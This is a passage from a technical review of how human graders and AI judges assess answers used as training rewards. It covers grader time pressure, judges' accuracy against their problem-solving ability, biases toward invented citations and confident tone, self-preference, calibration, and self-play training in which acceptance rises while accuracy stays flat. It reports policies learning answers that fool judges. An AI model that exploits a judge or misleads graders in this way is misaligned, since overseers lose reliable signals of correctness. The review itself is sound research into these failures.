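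This strongly rebuts the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect, but it covers only one of the three set-ups and involved no human graders. Even the improved policy was wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

Wen's team said the limited information was deliberate, because real graders often cannot check a long text either. The paper does not explain this choice, although a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. When a reward contains almost no information about correctness, as in the reading results, J is close to zero and training can reinforce only whatever else makes an argument score well.

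The programming result is less vulnerable, because its reward came from running the programs. Still, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The reward also had an obvious loophole, since a program that passed its two tests could fail every other test and still earn full marks. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate hurried graders, and its agreement with the graders' verdicts suggests that it did so fairly well.

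Time pressure limits how far these results generalize. The graders had three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes to read. They were already wrong more than 40% of the time before the model was trained on human feedback, so a grader who had read the whole passage would have started with a much lower error rate. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test more or less capable graders. They also note that people who give crowdsourced feedback may spend only about a minute on a response, so the time limits are not unrealistically strict.

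### A useful cue, too little time or too little knowledge

Graders might favor fluent work because fluency is usually a sign of quality, because they lack the time to check further, or because they lack the knowledge to. Each cause would need a different remedy. For example, more time will not help a grader who cannot understand the equations in the work.

Eriksson's results suggest that a grader's knowledge matters, since the meaningless equation impressed graduates in the humanities but not those in mathematics and science. A lack of knowledge probably also limited Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers, who could not look anything up and did worse on the more plausible misconceptions.

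On Wen and colleagues' reading task, lack of time more likely limited graders than lack of skill, because the passage contained the information they needed and people without a time limit had established the correct answers. On the programming task, the effects of time and skill are harder to separate. None of these experiments gave some graders more time than others, so the size of the effect of time is unknown.

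A lack of knowledge or time does not explain why graders who cannot check work lean towards confident answers instead of rejecting them. Hosking and colleagues' results show this most clearly. A grader can notice that a response misrepresents the request just by comparing the two texts, without outside knowledge. The crowd workers still marked this error less often in authoritative responses than in cautious ones, although it was more common in the authoritative ones. Their pay suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of responses. That may explain why they missed so many errors, but not why they missed more when the tone was authoritative. The difference suggests that they took confidence as a sign of accuracy.

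Relying on such signs can be reasonable until a policy is trained against them. Before training, the policies in Wen and colleagues' experiments often made contradictory arguments or wrote careless code, so a hurried grader could catch many of their mistakes. With the first reward used for the reading task, graders rejected 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards.

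## When AI judges can tell right answers from wrong ones on fixed tests

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, so researchers can test AI judges more thoroughly than human graders. They usually give a judge answers to problems with known solutions, withhold the solutions, and count the judge's mistakes. Some tests also measure how well the judge solves the same problems. Comparing the two results tests Chen and colleagues' assumption that a judge without an answer key can grade only as well as it can solve.

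### Judges that also had to solve the problems

Chen and colleagues tested their theory with two models as judges, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Haiku. Haiku also wrote the answers being judged. A program repeatedly revised Haiku's instructions and used the answer key, not the judges' scores, to decide which revisions to keep. Each judge also answered the questions itself.

| Questions | Judge | Solved by the judge | Highest AUC the theory allows | Measured AUC |
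|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The first three AUCs compare answers to the same question. On mathematics, Sonnet solved only slightly more than the 20% of questions expected from guessing, and its scores did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Haiku solved more factual questions than Sonnet but was worse at judging answers to them, perhaps because it was grading its own answers. Its AUC is almost exactly the 0.633 that the formula gives if all its mistakes match those in the answers, but noisy scoring would also lower the AUC.

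Only Haiku's AUC on graduate science exceeds the limit. Each science question had just one answer to grade, so this AUC may partly reflect an ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. That ability added 0.12 to Sonnet's AUC on factual questions. Haiku may also grade better than it solves, because seeing a proposed answer can help it recall relevant facts. If better grading alone explained the result, Haiku's competence while grading would have to be about 69% instead of 54%.

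Chen and colleagues then tested four judges from other developers. The table gives each judge's AUC, with the share of questions it solved in brackets. These AUCs are all calculated from answers pooled across questions.

| Judge | Factual questions | Graduate science | Research mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.80 (80%) | 0.76 (73%) | 0.31 (8%) |
| MiMo-7B | 0.67 (42%) | 0.47 (42%) | 0.57 (11%) |
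| DeepSeek-8B | 0.75 (35%) | 0.48 (37%) | 0.45 (14%) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 (33%) | 0.55 (26%) | 0.32 (21%) |

The results broadly fit the theory, most clearly for V4-Flash, which judged well on the two subjects it could solve and badly on the one it couldn't. In mathematics, two judges had AUCs of 0.31 and 0.32, well below chance, although Chen and colleagues describe the mathematics results as near-random. Those two judges scored the wrong answer higher in roughly two pairs out of three, so a policy trained on their scores would tend to get worse.

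The theory's exact limit fits these results less well. Four of the 12 AUCs are above the limit calculated from the table's figures. Two of the four are on factual questions, where the difficulty effect is large enough to explain them. That effect cannot explain MiMo's AUC of 0.57 on mathematics, because Chen and colleagues found almost no difficulty effect there. But MiMo solved only 11% of questions on which blind guessing should get 20%, so it probably often ran out of space before answering, and its measured competence may be too low.

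Sonnet solved 62.6% of the science questions when Chen and colleagues counted unfinished attempts as failures, and 84.0% when they excluded those attempts. Models tend to run out of space on questions they cannot solve, so excluding unfinished attempts leaves an easier set of questions. Using the higher figure would have raised the theoretical limit on Sonnet's AUC from 0.75 to 0.89. Even 62.6% may overstate its competence, since Sonnet solved only 54.7% of a similar set of questions that it was less likely to have seen in training.

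Performance on other tests also links solving problems with judging answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from difficult tasks on which crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to correctness. Models that solved more of its problems were also better at picking the correct response from a pair. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that compares numerical representations of texts instead of reasoning about them. The judge picked the correct response in 47.5% of JudgeBench pairs, which is no better than chance. Further training on people's preferences raised this by only 6 points.

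### A trial in which judges chose the revisions

Chen and colleagues propose measuring a judge's AUC on existing answers before letting it make decisions. A judge passes if its within-question AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than sampling error could explain. They tested this by letting judges decide which revisions of the instructions to keep, and compared the judges with an answer key and with random decisions.

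| Questions | Who decided | Final score | Harmful revisions accepted | Good revisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random decisions | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
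| Mathematics | Random decisions | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed the screen never accepted a harmful revision, but it rejected so many good ones that its final score was no better than random decisions achieved. It also finished slightly below the judge that failed. On mathematics, the failed judge did clearly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.425 on the screen and a lower final score than random decisions in every run.

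Chen and colleagues ran each setup only three times on factual tasks and twice on mathematics. On mathematics, even decisions based on the answer key were barely better than random ones, so the proposed revisions may have been of little use. The trial gives some reason to exclude judges that fail the screen, but no reason to expect good results from a judge that passes.

### Stronger authors' errors are harder to find

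A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, 15 models solved several thousand problems and then judged one another's solutions. To compare the solvers fairly, the researchers counted detected errors only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once.

The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Since its TPR cannot exceed 1, its J on Qwen3-32B's solutions was at most 0.17. Nearly all the judges tended to accept a larger share of wrong answers from stronger models, in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Some of the accepted answers may have been right and the answer key wrong, which would raise the acceptance rate most for the strongest models. But such errors would have to be very common to explain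 a rise of 51 percentage points.

The researchers had another model check 98,782 wrong solutions for obvious faults, such as contradictions, arithmetic slips or a missing final answer. Wrong solutions from stronger models had fewer of these faults. A strong model may overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the judge finds nothing wrong in the later steps. Judges that reasoned at length before deciding also caught fewer of the stronger models' errors.

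A policy that learns to solve more problems during training becomes a stronger author, so the judge may miss more of its remaining errors even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge. But the study compared different models rather than stages of one model's training, so it doesn't show how quickly this would happen.

A problem's difficulty mainly affects whether judges recognize correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that the judge in this study, GPT-4o, rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. It often worked out its own answer, got it wrong, and rejected a correct solution that didn't match. On hard problems, 39.1% of its mistaken rejections contained such an error. This partly supports the solver theory, but most of the mistaken rejections need another explanation.

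Judges did worse than chance on the hardest logic questions, many of which had only three or four options. Chen and colleagues' formula predicts this result for judges that solve fewer questions than blind guessing would.

### When a reference answer helps

A reference answer should help most when the judge cannot solve the problem. In Han and colleagues' tests on solar-cell research, reference answers almost eliminated Claude Opus 5.5's false acceptances. *Variation in Verification* cites *No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper by Krumdick and colleagues, as finding that judges' performance depends significantly on whether they can answer the question themselves. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that references written by leading models substantially improved weaker judges' accuracy, and that references written by people could improve strong judges too. Those tests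 measured general response quality, so the references were examples of good responses, not the only correct ones.

A reference can also mislead a judge. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, seeing the correct result lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The judges may have penalized acceptable responses for differing from the reference.

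Judges can also ignore the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they received, so an answer that matched the replacement should have counted as correct. The table shows the accuracy of five of these judges on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

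| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference. Accuracy barely dropped when that reference agreed with what the judge already believed, so the judges could evidently follow the instructions. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem considerably, and GPT-5 lost no more than 3 points in any test. Larger models were not consistently better.

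Many of the random replacements were absurd, such as one that replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with someone who had never played football. Plausible replacements generally did less harm. Overriding the reference can help in training, because answer keys contain mistakes and a judge that corrects one gives a better reward. But a judge that overrides a correct reference because of its own false belief fails in the cases where it most needs the reference.

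### Grading whole proofs

A correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, asked models to solve Olympiad-level inequality problems and checked the steps as well as the answers. OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, gave fully sound solutions to only 8% of the problems, and one model's accuracy fell by 65.5 percentage points once the steps counted. Four AI judges each looked for one kind of flaw. Three agreed with human labels at least 91% of the time, but the one that looked for errors in numerical calculations agreed only 71% of the time.

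A judge of complete proofs has to find flaws of any kind. IMO-GradingBench, a widely used test introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), has 1,000 AI-written solutions to 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. An expert marked each solution from 0 to 7. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best AI judge in that paper put only 54.0% of the solutions in the correct category out of four.

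The same paper describes an automatic grader whose results for 14 public models correlated with experts' marks at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. The grader had reference solutions and marking guidelines. The correlations were between models' average marks over 30 problems, and averaging cancels out many individual mistakes. But in training, each mark becomes a reward for one answer, so accuracy on individual solutions matters more.

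Newer judges do better. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, without reference solutions, on three sets of Olympiad-level proofs. In most cases, a proof counted as correct only if it had earned full marks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct proofs accepted and flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or a J of 0.53 to 0.75.

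The smaller judges accepted flawed proofs more often than the leading judges did, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but rejected correct proofs about equally often. Sometimes the judge repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved the proof, and sometimes it filled in a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it. Smaller judges were also more likely to change their verdict when they graded the same proof again.

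With different prompts, these judges could find many of the errors they had missed. Naik and colleagues used another AI system to develop 12 prompts, each asking for a different kind of check. For 137 of 140 errors, at least one of the 12 prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to identify the error correctly. But with the strictest prompt alone, it found only 108, and some prompts made it reject more than a third of correct proofs. Limited ability to solve problems is therefore only part of the reason a small judge accepts a flawed proof.

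Reference proofs may narrow the gap between small and leading judges further. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave judges a correct proof along with each solution in IMO-GradingBench and counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. On a sample of 200 solutions, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge that marked every solution as a fail would have agreed 71.5% of the time.

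Grayzel then ran three cheap judges on all 1,000 solutions. The table converts the results into this report's measures.

| Who had to accept the proof | TPR | FPR | J | Share of accepted proofs that experts failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 78% | 7% | 0.71 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 81% | 10% | 0.72 | 19% |
| At least two of the three | 91% | 16% | 0.75 | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 89% | 18% | 0.71 | 28% |
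| Gemma-4-31B alone | 95% | 28% | 0.68 | 36% |

J varies little between these arrangements, but the FPR varies fourfold. Requiring all three judges to agree is the safest choice here if false positives are the main worry. But the 15% of accepted proofs that are flawed, shown in the last column, depends on experts having passed about a third of all the proofs. If a policy proved only one problem in 20, about 62% of the accepted proofs would be flawed at the same error rates.

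In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a harder test. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors, producing 48 solutions with known flaws. They measured agreement with experts' marks on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and larger disagreements lower the score more. Two experts reached 0.76. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53. With both, the models they compared stayed below 0.70.

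Some small models did worse with the reference solution than without it, because they could not follow it and invented details. Other judges were too generous even with full information. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, gave 1.35 points too many out of 7 on average. Planted errors may be especially hard to catch because the rest of the proof is an expert's work, much as errors by strong authors are harder to catch than errors by weak ones. The 48 solutions to six problems are too few to rank judges precisely.

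Judges have done much better in some other tests. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), former Olympiad medallists reviewed 50 proofs that a judge had marked using a reference solution. They agreed with the judge on 48 about whether the problem had been solved. The judge accepted no failed proofs, and whenever its mark differed from theirs, it was lower. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an automated grading procedure gave almost all solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad the same marks as human graders. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded on their own, they made some significant errors and gave some models higher scores than the human graders did.

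In research mathematics, AI judges may be too strict. *LemmaBench* (2026) found that they tended to reject proofs for imprecision that mathematicians would consider insignificant. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a stricter grading procedure that reduced false acceptances of proofs in ordinary language by a factor of up to 2.5, but it also rejected more good proofs, so overall agreement with human graders did not improve. The experts' marks are also uncertain. In *IMProofBench* (2025), two experts marking the same research-level work from 0 to 3 gave the same mark 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time.

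### Answers written for no particular judge

The answers in nearly all these tests came from models that had not trained on the judge's verdicts. The errors that Ospanov and colleagues planted came closest to deliberate deception, but those errors followed a marking scheme and did not target any one judge's weaknesses.

Comparing weak and strong authors measures the effect of greater ability, but not how often a policy would learn the wrong answers its judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much fixed tests understate the false positives a policy could exploit in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a judge that passes their screen would remain useful under sustained training.

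## Style biases and confidence scores of AI judges on fixed tests

A judge's errors are most dangerous in training when they depend on something the policy can easily produce. Crowd workers missed more mistakes in answers that were worded assertively, and an AI judge might have a similar weakness. Researchers can test for this before training by changing an answer's style but not its correctness.

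### Citations, tone, formatting and length

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, built three such tests, each with 500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A language model rewrote the pairs to favor the wrong answer. In one test the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions. In another it sounded certain while the right answer hedged. In the last it had equations and labelled steps while the right answer was plain text. The table shows how often three recent judges, using their default reasoning, still chose the right answer. The last row uses pairs from an earlier test of whether judges prefer longer answers.

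| What might sway the judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Assertive tone | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |

Yin and colleagues report no results for the unaltered pairs, so some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with style. But the citation and tone tests drew on the same collection of questions, and all three judges scored at least 20 points lower on the citation test, where Gemma did no better than chance. Most of that gap probably comes from the citations themselves.

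Warning the judges about false authority raised their accuracy on the citation test to 91%, 83% and 75%. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would have got a perfect score. Claude corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes when it reviewed its own verdicts. In typical failures, its review identified the citation as invented and the claim as false but still reported no bias in the verdict.

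*Judging the Judges* measured bias toward formatting and length using pairs of answers with the same content, for which the right verdict is a tie. Its bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the formatted or longer version minus the share in which it prefers the plain or shorter one. For headings, bullet points and similar formatting, the score was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time. For answers padded to nearly three times their length, the scores ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

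Formatting mattered a great deal in one study and very little in the other. Both results make sense if judges use formatting mainly to break ties, since Yin and colleagues' judges could usually tell which answer was right. In training, a judge may have to score a group of wrong answers to a problem it cannot solve. Style could then determine which of them the trained model learns to give more often, although neither study tested this.

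A judge's score on a fixed test also depends on how often superficial features mislead it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges of answers about images and found that they tended to favor the more informative answer. Their accuracy was above 65% when this preference was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when it was misleading in half.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive language raised the scores of wrong mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average across 14 judges, none of which was a reasoning model. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that trivial content can also trigger approval in some judges.

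### Answers by the judge's own model

A judge that grades answers by a copy of itself might favor them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on problems with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without labels showing who wrote which. Most of the self-preference was justified. On competition mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own.

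But when its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. This figure is an unweighted average across seven opponents, and there were probably very few such cases against the weaker ones. Against GPT-4o, a strong opponent, the rate was 53%.

Judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict, especially in mathematics. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B did so 71% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 56% when it reasoned step by step. The rate was 35% for a related model trained to reason at length. On factual questions, the three rates were 76%, 57% and 56%.

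A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may be favoring itself, or it may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's work. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They reran four earlier studies with this control, which accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. On reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% of being better than a right answer, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

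The cause hardly matters for a policy in training, since a wrong answer gets the same reward either way, but the cause does affect the remedy. If the problem is mostly that the judge cannot detect the mistake, hiding the author's identity will not solve it.

Recent judges do respond to being told that an answer is theirs. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose story elements from a fixed list, which removed any clues from writing style, and then rate one another's selections. Without labels, the judges showed no clear self-preference once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But all ten judges rated selections labelled as their own higher than those labelled as another model's,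 by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. The task had no right answers, so it is unclear whether such a label would make a judge accept a wrong answer.

### Reading a judge's confidence

A judge that is easily swayed would do less harm if its score showed how unsure it was. Researchers can calculate its confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. If a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.15, its confidence in the answer is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. Researchers can also ask the judge for a number between 0 and 1, although one judge tested in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) failed to give a usable one up to 21% of the time. Another method is to ask for a verdict several times and use the share of approvals, so eight out of ten gives 0.8. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*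 (2026) describes a version that shows the judge a different person's past preferences before each vote. Researchers can also train a small classifier to estimate confidence from the judge's internal activity, as in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025).

Suppose a judge scores ten answers, of which four are correct.

| Judge's score | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
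| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The judge ranks the answers well, with an AUC of 0.83, but it is badly overconfident. Its average score is 0.80, while only 40% of the answers are correct.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between each score and the share of answers with that score that are correct, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.40. Real scores take many values, so researchers first sort them into ranges. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's score and 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

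Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Using the shares in the table, 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.8 becomes 0.25 and 0.6 becomes 0. The next table compares the recalibrated scores with the original ones and with those of a judge that gives every answer 0.4.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
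| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original judge, though it contains no information about which answers are correct. Recalibration keeps the order of the answers, so it cannot change the AUC. The recalibration is perfect here only because it used the same ten answers it was correcting. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the correction from one set of labelled answers and apply it to other answers.

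### How overconfident current judges are

Afrin and Shihab had 13 AI judges give confidence scores for short answers, summaries and programs written by small models. Eight judges with up to 7 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.414. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.299, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 always produces a Brier score of 0.25, so most of these judges did worse than that. The researchers describe the judge's input as including a reference answer, so these judges may not be reference-free, which would make the results more striking.

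Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two ways of measuring the confidence of judges that were built on the same 27-billion-parameter model and saw no reference answers. One used the probabilities of the answer tokens. The other used a readout, a component their company had trained to turn the model's internal state into probabilities. The readout was usually better calibrated, but it was still overconfident on the harder subjects. Answers to which it gave a probability above 0.9 were correct 87% of the time in mathematics, 76% in graduate science and 74% in programming, though the science figure rests on only 49 answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor attributed the shortfall to the limits of what the judge can check, since a judge that reads a program without running it may miss the rare input that makes it fail.

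### Whether recalibration carries over

A common correction, Platt scaling, fits just two numbers, a and b:

new score = σ(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)

Here s is the old score, and σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems. For the token probabilities, a was 0.718 and b was −0.799, which turns a score of 0.8 into 0.55. For the readout, a was 1.036 and b was −0.556, which turns 0.8 into 0.71. The researchers then applied the same correction to other subjects.

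| Subject | ECE of the readout, before → after | ECE of token probabilities, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for fitting) | 0.084 → 0.048 | 0.133 → 0.062 |
| Academic knowledge | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate science | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The correction improved the readout but made the token probabilities worse in all four new subjects. Refitting the readout on 100 labelled programming answers reduced its error on programming to 0.090.

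The correction carried over less well to harder problems within mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor picked out 1,758 problems that a small policy mostly failed and used the readout to score the answers the policy gave while training on them. The average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, whereas on the full range of problems the scores had been slightly too low. The readout still ranked the answers to hard problems well, with an AUC of 0.89, and at a cutoff of 0.5 it accepted 65% of the correct answers and about 10% of the wrong ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems but have not tried it. The judge is about 15 times the size of the policy and could probably solve some of these problems itself, so the overconfidence may well be worse on problems that the judge cannot solve either.

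Afrin and Shihab tested many more transfers, each time fitting a correction on 24 answers from one task and applying it to another. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases with the eight smallest judges and in 55% with the four newer ones, probably because the newer judges' original confidence scores left less to correct. A simpler correction with one adjustable number, fitted on 16 answers from the new task, made the score worse in only 9% of cases with the smallest judges. Developers should therefore label a few answers from the task they care about before relying on a correction from another.

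Unlabelled answers cannot fully replace those labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two tasks that look identical to the judge, although its answers are correct 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Without labels, any method must give both tasks the same score, so it will be off by at least 0.25 on one of them.

### What calibration can do for a reward

Calibration lets a reward reflect uncertainty. If the ten answers in the example were attempts at one problem, a cutoff of 0.5 would accept all of them under the original scores, so J would be zero. After recalibration, the same cutoff would accept three of the four correct answers and one of the six wrong ones, raising J to 0.58.

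Calibration also matters when GRPO uses the scores directly. Before recalibration, the four answers that scored 0.8, three of them wrong, are at the group average, so their advantage is zero. After recalibration their advantage is −0.50, so GRPO makes them less likely.

A calibrated judge can also abstain, leaving uncertain answers out of training or sending them to people. Abstaining has drawbacks, especially if the calibration correction comes from other tasks. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, such a correction reduced the share of answers the judges accepted from 74% to 37%. The expected loss from their decisions, which included a penalty for each abstention, rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

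Calibration does not give a judge knowledge it lacks, so a judge that gives every answer 0.5 can be calibrated and still useless. Even after the correction fitted on the new task, Afrin and Shihab's smallest judges had an average Brier score of 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 for giving every answer 0.5.

A judge can be calibrated overall and still overrate answers in a particular style. Suppose it gives 100 answers a score of 0.8, and 80 of them are correct. Ten of the 100 contain invented citations, and only two of those ten are correct. A policy that learned to invent citations could then receive a reward of 0.8 for answers that are right 20% of the time. A developer who knew about this weakness could correct it by calibrating the scores of answers with citations separately. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which tries to reduce calibration errors within groups of cases, warns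 that its method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. Those would include any style that the policy first develops during training.

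## Training experiments in which judges accept more answers but no more are correct

Three experiments from 2026 went beyond fixed tests and trained policies on a judge's verdicts. Zhou and Wang used school mathematics with a hidden answer key, and Liu and colleagues used open-ended requests.

### Self-play with a hidden answer check

In Zhou's experiment, one model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers and judged them, an arrangement called self-play. It wrote four answers to each of 128 school word problems, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and accepted those that scored at least 0.5. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. Zhou did three runs, each with two rounds of this process. The judge was instructed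 to solve each problem independently, but it could reply only with two scores and a short explanation, which left little room to work through the problem.

On 1,319 test problems, acceptance rose from 71.6% to 93.8% during training, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge–truth gap (acceptance minus accuracy) was already 51 points before training, and training added about 23 more. If the judge had accepted every answer, the gap at this accuracy would have been about 80 points.

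The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made the judge more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the untrained model judge answers to a sample of 128 problems from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing.

Zhou also ran a control in which the reward came from an exact comparison with the true answer. The judge–truth gap changed by less than a point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. This is good evidence that the judge's rewards caused the rise in acceptance, but weaker evidence that they prevented learning, because the policy learned very little even with perfect rewards.

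### Whether other judges accept the same errors

A policy that grades itself might learn quirks that only its own judge rewards. Zhou therefore gave the answers to judges that were not used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
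| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although Llama's increase was small. About half of the fall in Llama's J came from accepting fewer correct answers, down from about 75% before training to 65% afterwards. The table covers one run. Averaged over three runs, the panel of three judges accepted 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

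Using other judges for the reward did not prevent the problem. A Qwen policy trained with a Llama judge ended with a gap of 40 points. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not one of those judges, rose from 56% to 85%.

### With normal reasoning

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by requiring a fixed answer format and switching off its reasoning mode, which left many wrong answers for training to work on. With reasoning off, Qwen3 policies of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all ended with gaps of 53 to 64 points on the smaller sample.

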